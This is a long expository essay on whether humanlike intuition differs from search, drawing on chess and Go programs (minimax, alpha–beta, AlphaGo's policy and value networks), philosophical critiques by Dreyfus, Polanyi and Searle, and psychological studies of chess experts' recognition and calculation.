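# Is Humanlike Intuition a Distinct Capability or a Product of Search Depth?

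## What would it mean for intuition to be separate from search?

In research on expertise and artificial intelligence, intuition is a judgment that a person or machine reaches without stepping through the alternatives one by one. Gobet and Chassy's *Expertise and Intuition* opens with the usual examples, a radiologist who recognizes a disease almost at once and a chess grandmaster who sees the right move without working it out. Search is the slower procedure of listing possible moves or steps, following them to where they lead, and comparing the results. People do both, but critics of AI have long argued that machines only search, and that what looks like judgment in a chess program is speed.

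That charge is hard to assess without first asking what it would take for intuition and search to be separate. Board games are a good place to work this out because the rules determine every legal move, and a researcher can measure how much a program searches or stop it from searching at all.

### Game trees and the cost of looking ahead

A game tree for chess has one branch for each legal move from the current position, then one for each legal reply from each new position, and so on. A ply is a single move by one player, so a White move and Black's reply make two plies. The depth of a search is the number of plies it looks ahead. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) takes about 30 legal moves as typical of a chess position. With 30 moves at every position, there are 30 lines of play at a depth of one ply, 900 at two, 810,000 at four, and 729 million at six.

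A program that has generated these lines still has to choose among them. Shannon's method, minimax, works backward from the ends of the lines, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine final positions, each scored from White's point of view. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move that guarantees +1.

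Even the most mechanical chess program involves judgment in how it scores positions. Shannon proposed a rough formula: count 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, take off half a point for each weak pawn, add a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtract the same total for the opponent. Shannon also pointed out that this formula fails in the middle of a queen exchange. White is a queen ahead for one ply, until Black recaptures, so a count taken at that moment is meaningless. Searching one ply further corrects the error. In *Learning to Play*, the computer scientist Aske Plaat (2020) describes this pairing of a search function with an evaluation function as the standard design from the earliest days of computer chess up to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

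### Policy, value and Monte Carlo tree search

Later programs replaced the hand-written formula with neural networks. A value network estimates the expected result from a position, and a policy network gives each legal move a probability. Each produces its output in a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network's layers. A forward pass takes the same amount of computation whether the position has an obvious recapture or has puzzled analysts for years.

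In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues present AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and explain how its two networks reduce search in different ways. A value estimate reduces the depth of a search because it replaces everything below the point where the search stops. A policy reduces the breadth because the program can ignore improbable moves. If a policy keeps only three moves in each position, the 810,000 four-ply lines in the earlier example fall to 81. If instead a reliable value estimate lets the program stop after two plies, 900 positions remain. Using both leaves nine positions. However, the search never reaches a good move that the policy has thrown out.

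AlphaGo puts the networks together in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly extends the most promising lines. Minimax in its plain form tries every move. MCTS samples, and deliberately misses some. Each round, or simulation, starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of earlier visits. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there and updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

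Suppose moves A, B and C have policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Suppose also that unvisited moves start with Q = 0 and the bonus u is P/(1 + N). The first simulation takes A, and the value network rates the resulting position at +0.1. A's total is now 0.1 + 0.6/2 = 0.4, against 0.3 for B, so the second simulation also takes A. It goes one ply deeper and finds a strong reply, worth −0.3. A's average drops to −0.1 and its bonus to 0.6/3 = 0.2, for a total of 0.1. B's total is still 0.3, so after only two evaluations the search switches to B, even though the policy gave A twice B's probability.

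(The original AlphaGo evaluated positions at the edge of the tree in a slightly richer way. It averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a faster and weaker policy finished the game.)

Searchless play means choosing a move from network outputs with no tree search. A policy network needs one forward pass, which in AlphaGo went through 13 layers and took about 3 milliseconds. A value network needs one pass for each legal move, around 30 in chess, because the program has to score the position after each move. A program that uses a value network this way is searchless only in the sense that it looks no further than one move ahead.

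### Two ways to play perfectly

In principle, either judgment or search alone is enough for perfect play. Shannon imagined an exact evaluation function that returns +1 for a won position, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program with that function would need to search only one ply, trying each legal move and choosing the one that leads to the highest value. It would never spoil a won or drawn position. Such a function exists for Nim, a game in which players remove matches from piles. A player can compute it by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

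At the other extreme, a program searches every line to the end of the game and needs no judgment, because the rules determine the score for a checkmate or a draw. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 lines, so a machine that calculated one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon also considered a dictionary that gives the correct move for each of the roughly 10^43 possible positions, which is just as impractical. He noted that the entries could come from an exhaustive calculation or from a chess master. Either way, the machine would answer instantly once the dictionary was full, and nobody watching its moves could tell whether they came from an earlier search or a master's judgment.

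### Measuring strength

Researchers usually compare players with and without search on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in ratings into an expected score. If the opponent's rating is higher by some gap, a player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. For a gap of 230 points, 10^(230/400) is about 3.76, so the weaker player can expect 1/4.76 = 0.21 points per game and the stronger one 0.79. Silver and colleagues give the same correspondence, 230 points for a 79% chance of winning.

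The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that a chess program scores roughly 80% of the points against an opponent searching one ply less, which corresponds to a gain of about 240 Elo for that ply. Ratings have meaning only within the pool of players that produced them, so a program rated 2,500 among programs and a person rated 2,500 among human tournament players may not be equally strong.

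### What people mean by intuition

Arguments over machine intuition tend to slide between three meanings of the word.

In the behavioural sense, intuition is good judgment without search. We can test for it by taking away time or search and measuring how good the judgment still is. Anything that passes has intuition in this sense. Even the Nim formula passes, so this definition is easy to meet.

Another meaning concerns mechanism. The psychologist Herbert Simon defined intuition as recognizing patterns stored in memory, without working through options one by one. Good moves alone can't show that a system works this way, because it might choose them quickly by running through future moves internally. A forward pass could fit a short calculation of this kind, since its layers run one after another. To find out whether a system does this, researchers have to look at what the layers compute.

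The last meaning is about experience, the feeling of grasping a situation as a whole. This mattered a great deal to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that an expert takes in a chess position without analysing it into parts. But the feeling is a poor guide to performance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe Kahneman's early job assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Kahneman felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, yet he remained convinced. He called this the illusion of validity.

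Experiments on game-playing networks and language models mainly provide evidence about behaviour and mechanism. A network that plays superb chess without search might still lack anything like the experience of holistic understanding that Dreyfus describes. But that claim implies nothing about what machines can or cannot do, unless the critic also argues that good performance depends on that experience.

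### Three hypotheses and what they predict

In chess, searching every line to the end of the game could replace intuition entirely. The hypothesis that intuition is a distinct capability that search cannot replace must therefore be about searches that are practical to run, or about problems with no list of legal moves and no final score to search toward.

Alternatively, intuition and search are interchangeable ways to use computation. Alpha–beta pruning, a refinement of minimax, is an example. It skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, and it skips more of them the better the program guesses which move to examine first. With perfect guesses, a four-ply search covers about 1,800 lines instead of 810,000 and finds an equally good move. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) used experiments in chess, Othello and checkers to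 draw a trade-off curve between search and knowledge. The amount of search that a given gain in knowledge can replace need not be constant. In Othello and checkers, each further ply helped less, and Junghanns and Schaeffer argue that the steady gains others had reported for chess were misleading.

Alternatively, intuition may be stored search. This is close to Simon's account as Gobet and Chassy present it, in which a player first finds a solution by slow problem solving and later retrieves it from memory when a similar pattern turns up. Machine learning has a parallel distinction. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts direct optimizers, which look for the best answer to the current case, with amortized ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions. AlphaGo's value network shows how much computation amortization can save. One evaluation came close to the accuracy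 of playing games out to the end with a strong policy, using 15,000 times less computation, though the network first had to be trained on 30 million positions from self-play games.

| Hypothesis | Take search away | Add search | Change the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct capability | Judgment stays strong; search without judgment stays weak at any affordable depth | Little help where judgment is wrong | Judgment carries over to cases that no earlier search covered |
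| Interchangeable | Strength drops by an amount that a better network can make up | Strength rises and can make up for a weaker network | More search buys back whatever judgment loses |
| Stored search | Small loss on familiar kinds of position, large loss elsewhere | Small gain where training covered the ground, large gain beyond it | Judgment decays with distance from training; fresh search restores it |

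Interchangeability and stored search could both be true, since storing the results of search is one way of trading search for judgment. They differ on where the judgment comes from. If search and judgment are merely interchangeable, a network could acquire good judgment from any source. On the simplest version of stored search, a network should become strong only if there was a search somewhere in its history, and it should approach the strength of that search without exceeding it. People may have done the searching. AlphaGo's first policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games, and those players had presumably calculated.

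If extra search fails to correct a bad judgment, the system may lack a distinct capability that search cannot supply, or the same bad judgment may have steered the search. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) observes that an MCTS planner with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. On a realistic budget, however, the planner relies on its networks at every step, and a move with a policy probability near zero gets almost no exploration bonus to make the search try it.

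The last column is the hardest to test because "new" can mean different things. Almost every middlegame position in chess is new in that nobody has played it before, and a good player copes because the old regularities still hold. A rule change removes some of those regularities. Kahneman and Klein conclude that human intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its patterns. A network's failure after a rule change is therefore evidence that it lacks a human capability only if human experts, with as little practice under the new rules, would still judge positions well.

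## Why do critics say that AI lacks intuitive judgment?

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, collected such episodes and argued that they had a common cause. In his view, people see what matters in a situation before they reason about it, and the programs lacked this ability.

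Later critics have made similar charges against quite different machines. Some of their arguments apply only to programs with hand-written rules, some to search, and some to anything a computer could do. A neural network that learns from examples has no hand-written rules of play, so the first kind of argument does not apply to it, but the last kind does because the network is still a computation.

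### Dreyfus on zeroing in

Dreyfus's main example is a transcript, quoted by Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that the opponent's rook is undefended, and only then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, a queen check wins the rook. Dreyfus calls the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a player considers well under 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus thought this was too few to cover both a piece-by-piece inspection of the board and the calculation that follows. On his account, cues from all over the board stay at the margin of attention and make one area look promising or dangerous. He compares this to the way the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a facade because we are dimly aware of the rest of the house.

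Dreyfus argues against the idea that the player is counting out moves unconsciously. If the unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should run to the end and deliver the best move. If it is poor, a slow conscious version of the same process should be no better. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because a quick process could be good at finding candidate moves and bad at checking them. AlphaGo works roughly this way, with a policy network that suggests moves and a search that checks them. But anyone who defends unconscious counting on these grounds has conceded that the quick process is something other than counting out, which was Dreyfus's narrower point.

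The full argument runs as follows.

1. Skilled players find the important part of a position without examining the alternatives one by one.
2. A digital computer handles only discrete, unambiguous pieces of information. It must therefore either examine alternatives one by one or follow rules that fix in advance what is important.
3. In chess and Go, examining alternatives leads to exponential growth, and fixed rules throw out good moves.
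4. Digital computers can therefore handle chess and Go only to a small extent.

Dreyfus defends the second premise with the example of danger. He argues that a program that defines danger by a few fixed features will play crudely, while one that tries to account for every consequence, however indirect, will get stuck in a loop. A human player makes the idea of danger only as precise as the decision requires.

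Dreyfus applied his conclusion to every digital computer. He thought further progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only known prototype. But his evidence came from programs that combined search with hand-written rules, and learned networks are a counterexample to the second premise. AlphaGo's value network runs on digital hardware and judges a position without working through the consequences or relying on a human definition of danger. Dreyfus also said that a chess player who could zero in on an area and use a machine to count out the moves would be a formidable opponent. AlphaGo is close to that arrangement, with a network in place of the human.

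None of this settles whether people really do take in positions as wholes, which is a matter for experiments on experts.

### The objection after neural networks

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that neural networks escape the objection to rules, because a network can learn to respond well in some domain without containing a theory of it. In a later essay on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Hubert Dreyfus held that simulated networks share "crucial structural features" with human skill, in which past experience disposes a person to respond to new situations without consulting a mental description of them.

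The brothers' new objection was that a network may not generalize as people do. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, just as the "continue this sequence" questions on intelligence tests have more than one possible answer. Most people agree on which answer is reasonable, but a network may pick a different one. Its designer can choose an architecture that rules out the unreasonable answers, but then the good sense is the designer's and will not carry over to other contexts. They suggested that a network might need a brain's size and structure, along with a humanlike body, needs and emotions, to generalize as people do.

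Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, illustrate the problem with a story they call a legend. The army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with half-hidden tanks from photographs of woods without them. It did well, even on pictures held back from training, but failed completely on a new batch. The original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Their broader point, which doesn't depend on the story being true, is that two networks trained on the same cases from different initial settings can agree on every training case but disagree about new ones. Human experts tend to agree even though each has seen different cases in a different order. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that for a chess master, "the right move just pops into his head".

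In board games this objection seems weaker than it first appears, because the result of the game shows which generalizations are good. A Go network does not need human emotions to learn that a certain shape loses, and losing corrects networks with different starting points. The objection has more force in conversation or in running a business, where people's purposes help determine what counts as a sensible response and there is often no final score. It also differs in kind from the 1965 claim, because the Dreyfuses were now predicting that networks unlike us would go wrong on new cases, and evidence can count against that prediction.

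### Polanyi on what experts cannot tell

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observes that people can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, or with a wrong idea of it. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to recognize it at the bedside. Recognizing faces is similar. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognized the man only from a film of him walking.

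Polanyi's view also had some experimental support. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Polanyi argues that we rely on such details while attending to the whole they make up, and that we perform worse if we turn our attention to the details. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke.

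This is an account of human knowledge. To turn it into an argument about machines, a critic has to add a premise about programming:

1. Experts rely on cues that they cannot put into words.
2. Programmers can give a machine only knowledge that somebody can put into words.
3. Programmers therefore cannot give a machine an expert's judgment.

The added premise describes the rule-based programs of the time fairly well, but it is false of learned networks. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016), Nielsen gives the example of strong Go players who say that a position has "good shape". Programmers tried for decades to turn such remarks into a formula and failed. AlphaGo learned something similar through billions of tiny adjustments, using human games and games against itself, and Nielsen adds that no one really understands why the result is good. Much like the cyclist, its developers could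 not say how the skill worked.

Polanyi's argument is therefore effective against hand-written rules, but I see little in it that counts against search or computation in general. An expert's inability to state a procedure does not show that no procedure exists, and Polanyi's own evidence supports this. The subjects in the shock experiment could not name the syllables, but the experimenters could, because they had chosen them. Polanyi also grants that motion studies can identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, though he thinks such studies are always incomplete.

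A critic might say instead that tacit knowledge is a form of awareness, and that machines have no awareness. Polanyi supports this argument less than one might expect, because he allows that our awareness of a cue may be entirely unconscious.

### Deep Blue and search without understanding

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in their six-game match in May 1997, examining about 200 million positions per second. A person considers three to five per second at best, according to CSIRO's *Will our human intuition be a match for true artificial intelligence?* (2016). Many commentators concluded that the machine had won without any judgment. A 1997 article carried by the Washington Examiner says that "the successful machines simply calculate" and contrasts this "brute force" with artificial intelligence proper, which would teach a machine discrimination and pattern recognition.

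This description of Deep Blue leaves out its evaluation function, which combined more than 8,000 factors, as Nielsen explains. For example, a pawn in front of its own rook normally lowers the rook's value, but Deep Blue lowered it less if the pawn could move out of the way by making a capture. Deep Blue's developers thought this detail was crucial to its play in the second game against Kasparov, then the world champion. In that game, Kasparov expected the machine to go after material, but it played a quiet bishop move instead. He thought the move was too sophisticated for a computer and alleged that a grandmaster had intervened. The move he took for human judgment came from search combined with hand-written chess knowledge.

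Critics have also underrated what search can do. The CSIRO article, by the engineer David Ireland, shows a chess ending in which White wins by walking the king around a wall of blocked pawns. People can see the plan, but Ireland says that most programs miss it because it takes a search of 20 plies, and he counts about 10 trillion positions at 15 plies. In the comments, a reader posted the log of an engine that reached 15 plies after only 23,692 positions, so a good search can look that far ahead while examining far fewer positions than Ireland counts. At 18 plies, after 44,809 positions and 47 milliseconds, the engine's estimate of White's advantage rose from 2.7 pawns to 4.5. The log gives only the first move of each line, so it doesn't prove that the engine had found the whole walk.

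The philosopher John Searle raised a deeper objection that does not depend on how a machine chooses its moves or how good they are. In The New York Review of Books in April 1999, he imagined a man in a locked room who does not know how to play chess. The man receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent chess positions. He looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols back, and he wins if the book is good enough.

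1. The man carries out a chess program and wins, but he does not understand chess.
2. A computer that carries out the program has nothing to understand chess with that the man lacks.
3. Carrying out a chess program is therefore not enough for understanding chess.

Searle's argument applies to any computation. He says that neural networks are "no help", because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. AlphaGo would therefore fare no better under the argument than Deep Blue. Because the argument is so general, it can't be used to predict how well a machine plays. Searle assumes, for the sake of argument, that computers will be able to do everything their enthusiasts expect, and says this is irrelevant to the question of consciousness and cognition.

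In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) disputes the inference that a machine lacks intelligence because its calculation is "blind". He argues that any explanation of intelligence must break it down into parts that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron is as blind as a line of Deep Blue's code. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill consists mostly of comparing the position with 10,000 others the grandmaster has studied. We call the result insight because the right comparison "just occurs" to the player, but if a computer made the same comparisons, we would see all the work and call it mechanical. McDermott still thought Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow that it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Simon, however, considered Deep Blue a thinker because human thought consists of recognition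 and selective search, the Spokesman-Review reported in 1996.

McDermott's reply seems right, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue had intuition. The machine chose its moves by stepping through alternatives, and intuition is supposed to work without doing that. If Deep Blue had any intuition in the behavioural sense, it was in the evaluation function, which did no searching itself.

### The opposite complaint

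With neural networks, the complaint changed from a lack of intuition to a lack of reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on them, said at the prize banquet in December 2024 that the new AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". The transcript is in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*. Hinton meant this partly as praise, since he went on to say that such AI would make highly intelligent and knowledgeable assistants possible.

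In a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, presented reasoning as what AI was missing. The lecture, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", used Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). But in November 2024 Bengio wrote in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's progress on deliberation had led him and many colleagues to think that AI might be close to human-level reasoning.

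François Chollet's criticism concerns how AI handles new tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" and argued that a system with enough training data can become highly skilled without being very intelligent in this sense. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on his test of unfamiliar puzzles, he acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

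Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) make a stronger form of the complaint in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*. They compare language models to System 1, though only as a metaphor, and argue that intuitive systems fail in truly new situations, so human reason must constantly govern them. The basic observation is older than language models. In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that neural networks had trouble with stepwise problem solving, while rule-based programs had trouble with perception.

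The claims "AI only searches and has no intuition" and "AI has intuition but cannot reason" contradict each other if they describe the same system doing the same task and use "intuition" in the same sense. The first denies that the system judges well without stepping through alternatives, and the second says that it does. Both can be true of different systems, since the first roughly fits Deep Blue and the second roughly fits a language model that has to answer at once. Neither fits AlphaGo, which has both a policy network and a search. The second also doesn't necessarily apply to a language model that writes out a chain of thought before answering, which lets it work in steps.

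A critic could also keep both complaints by applying them to different tasks. Nielsen warns that "intuition" covers many different mental activities, and that networks may capture some of them well and others badly. That is reasonable, but the critic then has to say which judgments are missing. The remaining option is to use "intuition" in a different sense, and say that a network judges well at a glance but lacks the experience of grasping a situation. That lack would not by itself explain any of the network's mistakes.

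### Is the right output enough?

Nielsen thinks AlphaGo captured something very close to a Go player's intuition. If intuition is defined by behaviour, the same is hard to deny of any network that judges well in a single forward pass. Critics usually reply that a system can produce the right output without understanding anything. Searle introduced the locked-room thought experiment in *Minds Brains Programs* (1980). A man in the room follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese.

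Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book Searle had reviewed in 1999, replied in the May issue of The New York Review of Books. He argued that the man in Searle's thought experiment is only one component and that the whole system understands, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. He added that a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of a brain would be more than a simulation. Searle answered that the phrase is ambiguous. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to arithmetic problems, but it does not have the conscious thoughts he has while solving them.

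The calculator example shows only that two systems can give the same answers without having the same experience. It gives no reason to expect the calculator to get a sum wrong. And if a machine's method feels alien to us, that is weak evidence that our own method is different. McDermott points out that speech-recognition programs of the 1990s used a statistical technique called Hidden Markov Models. Most people have never heard of these, but their brains might still do something similar when they recognize a word.

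A better reason to doubt that output is enough is that nobody ever sees all of it. Nielsen describes a network that was extremely good at recognizing images but misclassified them once researchers made changes too small for a person to notice. On ordinary pictures, its output had looked like human perception. Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess moves has the same weakness in an extreme form, because it would give a perfect move in every position but become useless if the rules changed. The mechanism matters in practice because it affects what a system will do in cases that nobody has tried.

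Researchers can test this version of the rejoinder by giving networks and people the same unfamiliar cases or by examining what the networks compute. Searle's version is untestable because he would still say that a network understood nothing even if it matched human experts on every case anyone could devise, so no result in chess or Go would bear on whether he was right.

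## How much do human experts see at a glance, and how much do they calculate?

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess positions to players of different strengths and had them think aloud while they chose a move. The world-class players focused on the promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, though they did not consider many more moves overall. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

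De Groot concluded that perception, trained by years of practice, gives a strong player quick access to knowledge. He did not conclude that strong players stop calculating, and most of his 460-page book describes how they search. He also compared a narrow range of skill, mostly grandmasters with candidate masters, who rate about 600 Elo points above the average player. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, point out that later studies with a wider range of players consistently found that stronger players search more.

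In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's experiment some 70 years later with 22 players, from good club players to grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and all the players searched much faster than those in the earlier studies. De Groot's overall conclusions still held.

### How recognition could produce a move

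De Groot's strong players could also remember a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon built a theory on this in 1973. They asked players to rebuild a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds, and to copy another that stayed in view. A master worked in larger groups of pieces than weaker players did. Chase and Simon called these familiar groups chunks. A player who sees a 24-piece position in groups of four or five has to remember only five or six items instead of 24. Some chunks also carry information about what to do, such as the kind of move that tends to work, so recognizing one brings a candidate move to mind before the player has calculated anything.

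Critics objected that a chunk contains at most five or six pieces, which seems too few to single out a good move in a particular position. Gobet and Simon answered with template theory. When a player meets a chunk often enough, it develops into a template, which has a fixed core and open slots. The core might be the pawn structure of a familiar opening, with slots for the pieces that vary from game to game. An expert can add information to a template in about 250 milliseconds, so a few glances may be enough to take in most of the board. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. Researchers can't count chunks directly, so they inferred these numbers from computer simulations of the memory task.

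On both theories, recognition and calculation are hard to separate. Players recognize patterns on the board and in every position they imagine, so better recognition also improves search. In SEARCH, Gobet's computer model of this process, chunks and templates affect search depth in two opposite ways. They suggest moves automatically, which makes it easier to look further ahead, and they supply evaluations, which make looking ahead less necessary. When the model has 150,000 chunks, roughly grandmaster level, 62% of the moves in its search come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. If people work like this, deep search by experts is weak evidence of how much they rely on recognition.

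The psychologist Gary Klein found a similar mixture outside chess. He and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who rarely have time to list their options. The commanders usually came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. In what Klein calls a recognition-primed decision, the situation brings a plausible action to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out. The commander goes ahead if it works in imagination, and otherwise adjusts it or turns to the next most plausible action. Kahneman and Klein describe the way the action comes to mind as automatic and the imagining as deliberate. The deliberate part is a very narrow search, since it considers one action at a time and stops at the first that seems good enough.

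They also describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, so their knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's sense. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific cases with them. Some of the cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses.

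A quick move can also come from memory. Chassy and Gobet analyzed 76,562 games from 2008 and recorded when a player first left the known opening sequences. From this they estimated that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. This is the clearest human case of stored search, and they call it "compiled search" because generations of players worked out the lines and a modern master only has to learn them.

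### What players keep when time is short

Blitz chess helps separate recognition from calculation because players have little time to calculate, with about five minutes each for the whole game. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) reasoned that if players differ mainly in fast processes such as recognition, their blitz results should closely follow their overall ratings. This held across three samples of blitz tournaments, where performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in rating, although players had less than 5% of the normal time.

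Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, give the full range as 64% to 81% and note that Burns compared rank orders. Those figures correspond to rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. Burns also found that blitz narrows the gap between stronger and weaker players, but by less at higher levels of skill. We would expect this if the better of two club players wins partly by calculating better.

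Another test comes from the matches Garry Kasparov played against national teams while he was world champion, facing four to eight strong players at once. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon reported that Kasparov performed only slightly below his usual level, and concluded that recognition matters much more than looking ahead in such play.

"Slightly" here refers to a drop from Kasparov's ordinary rating of 2750 to 2646 in the simultaneous games. The philosopher Barbara Montero considered this drop substantial, and the psychologist Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues pointed out that it would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to about 60th. Both "slight" and "substantial" are accurate. A player rated 104 points below an opponent can expect about 0.35 points per game, which is a clear disadvantage but far from hopeless, and dozens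 of players are within 104 points of the top of the rating list. The estimate is also imprecise. Gobet later added four more matches and got a median performance of 2682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points.

A chess program gives a rough idea of how much the same handicap would weaken a player who depended on search. Suppose that playing six opponents leaves a sixth of the usual time for each move. With 30 legal moves and ideal move ordering, alpha–beta search needs between five and six times as much work for each extra ply, so the program would search about one ply less deeply. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that each ply was worth 240 Elo points, which is more than twice what Kasparov lost. The comparison is crude because the 240 points come from games between machines, but it supports Gobet and Simon's interpretation more than the ranking does.

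### Judging a position in five seconds

Playing a game involves both evaluating positions and choosing moves, and a player can sometimes find the right move by looking at only part of the board. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 63 players to evaluate whole positions. The players ranged from candidate masters to the world elite, including eight rated above 2700 at a time when only 39 people in the world had reached that level. Each player saw 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds each, and rated them on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black (−3) to a decisive advantage for White (+3). The researchers treated a chess program's evaluation as correct and counted how many steps away each answer was.

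The average error fell from 1.58 steps for candidate masters to 1.52 for masters, 1.39 for international-level players and 1.17 for the world-class group. Skill accounted for 44% of the variance in players' errors, and the fitted line was

error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo.

By this formula, a player rated 2100 is wrong by about 1.63 steps on average and a player rated 2700 by about 1.20. The stronger players did not take longer to answer, so extra time does not explain their greater accuracy.

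These errors are large. The study used eight positions for each step of the scale, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have been wrong by 12/7, or about 1.71 steps, on average. Candidate masters, who are far better than almost all chess players, did only a little better than that. The world-class players did much better but still missed by more than a step, so neither group could judge positions reliably at a glance.

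The experiment also bears on Dreyfus's claim that experts take in a situation as a whole. Chassy and colleagues argued that if experts do this all at once, the number of pieces should make no difference. If players instead build up the whole from chunks and templates, crowded positions should be harder because there is more to recognize in the same five seconds. The average error was 1.31 steps for the simple positions, which averaged about 16 pieces, and 1.50 for the complex ones, which averaged about 25.

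The researchers, two of whom had developed the template account of intuition, conclude that experts reach a holistic understanding but assemble it piece by piece. The result is evidence against the idea that experts grasp every position immediately and equally well. It is weaker evidence that they use chunks. The complex positions also had more legal moves, about 40 compared with 29, so a player who tried to calculate for five seconds would have found them harder too. A follower of Dreyfus could also say that some positions are harder to grasp as a whole than others.

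The players had no time for the extensive analysis that players do in a tournament. Chassy and colleagues argue that five seconds is too short even to count up to 24 pieces in words, let alone to weigh king safety against pawn structure. That rules out an explicit checklist, but the players may still have briefly considered an obvious exchange, especially since most answers came a second or more after the position had disappeared.

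### What the missing time costs

Burns measured differences between players, as did Chassy and colleagues. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst instead measured how much worse the same players get when they have less time. They compared classical and rapid games between top grandmasters, and counted a move as a blunder if a computer judged it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. Blunders rose from 5.02 per 1,000 moves in classical games to 6.85 in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed.

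Gobet replied that the same figures could support recognition. The players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5% more blunders, which would be a surprisingly small increase if search were the key to their skill. He added that nobody could say whether the increase was large without knowing how often weaker players blunder. He also objected that the computer caught only gross mistakes, while top players more often lose by accumulating small ones.

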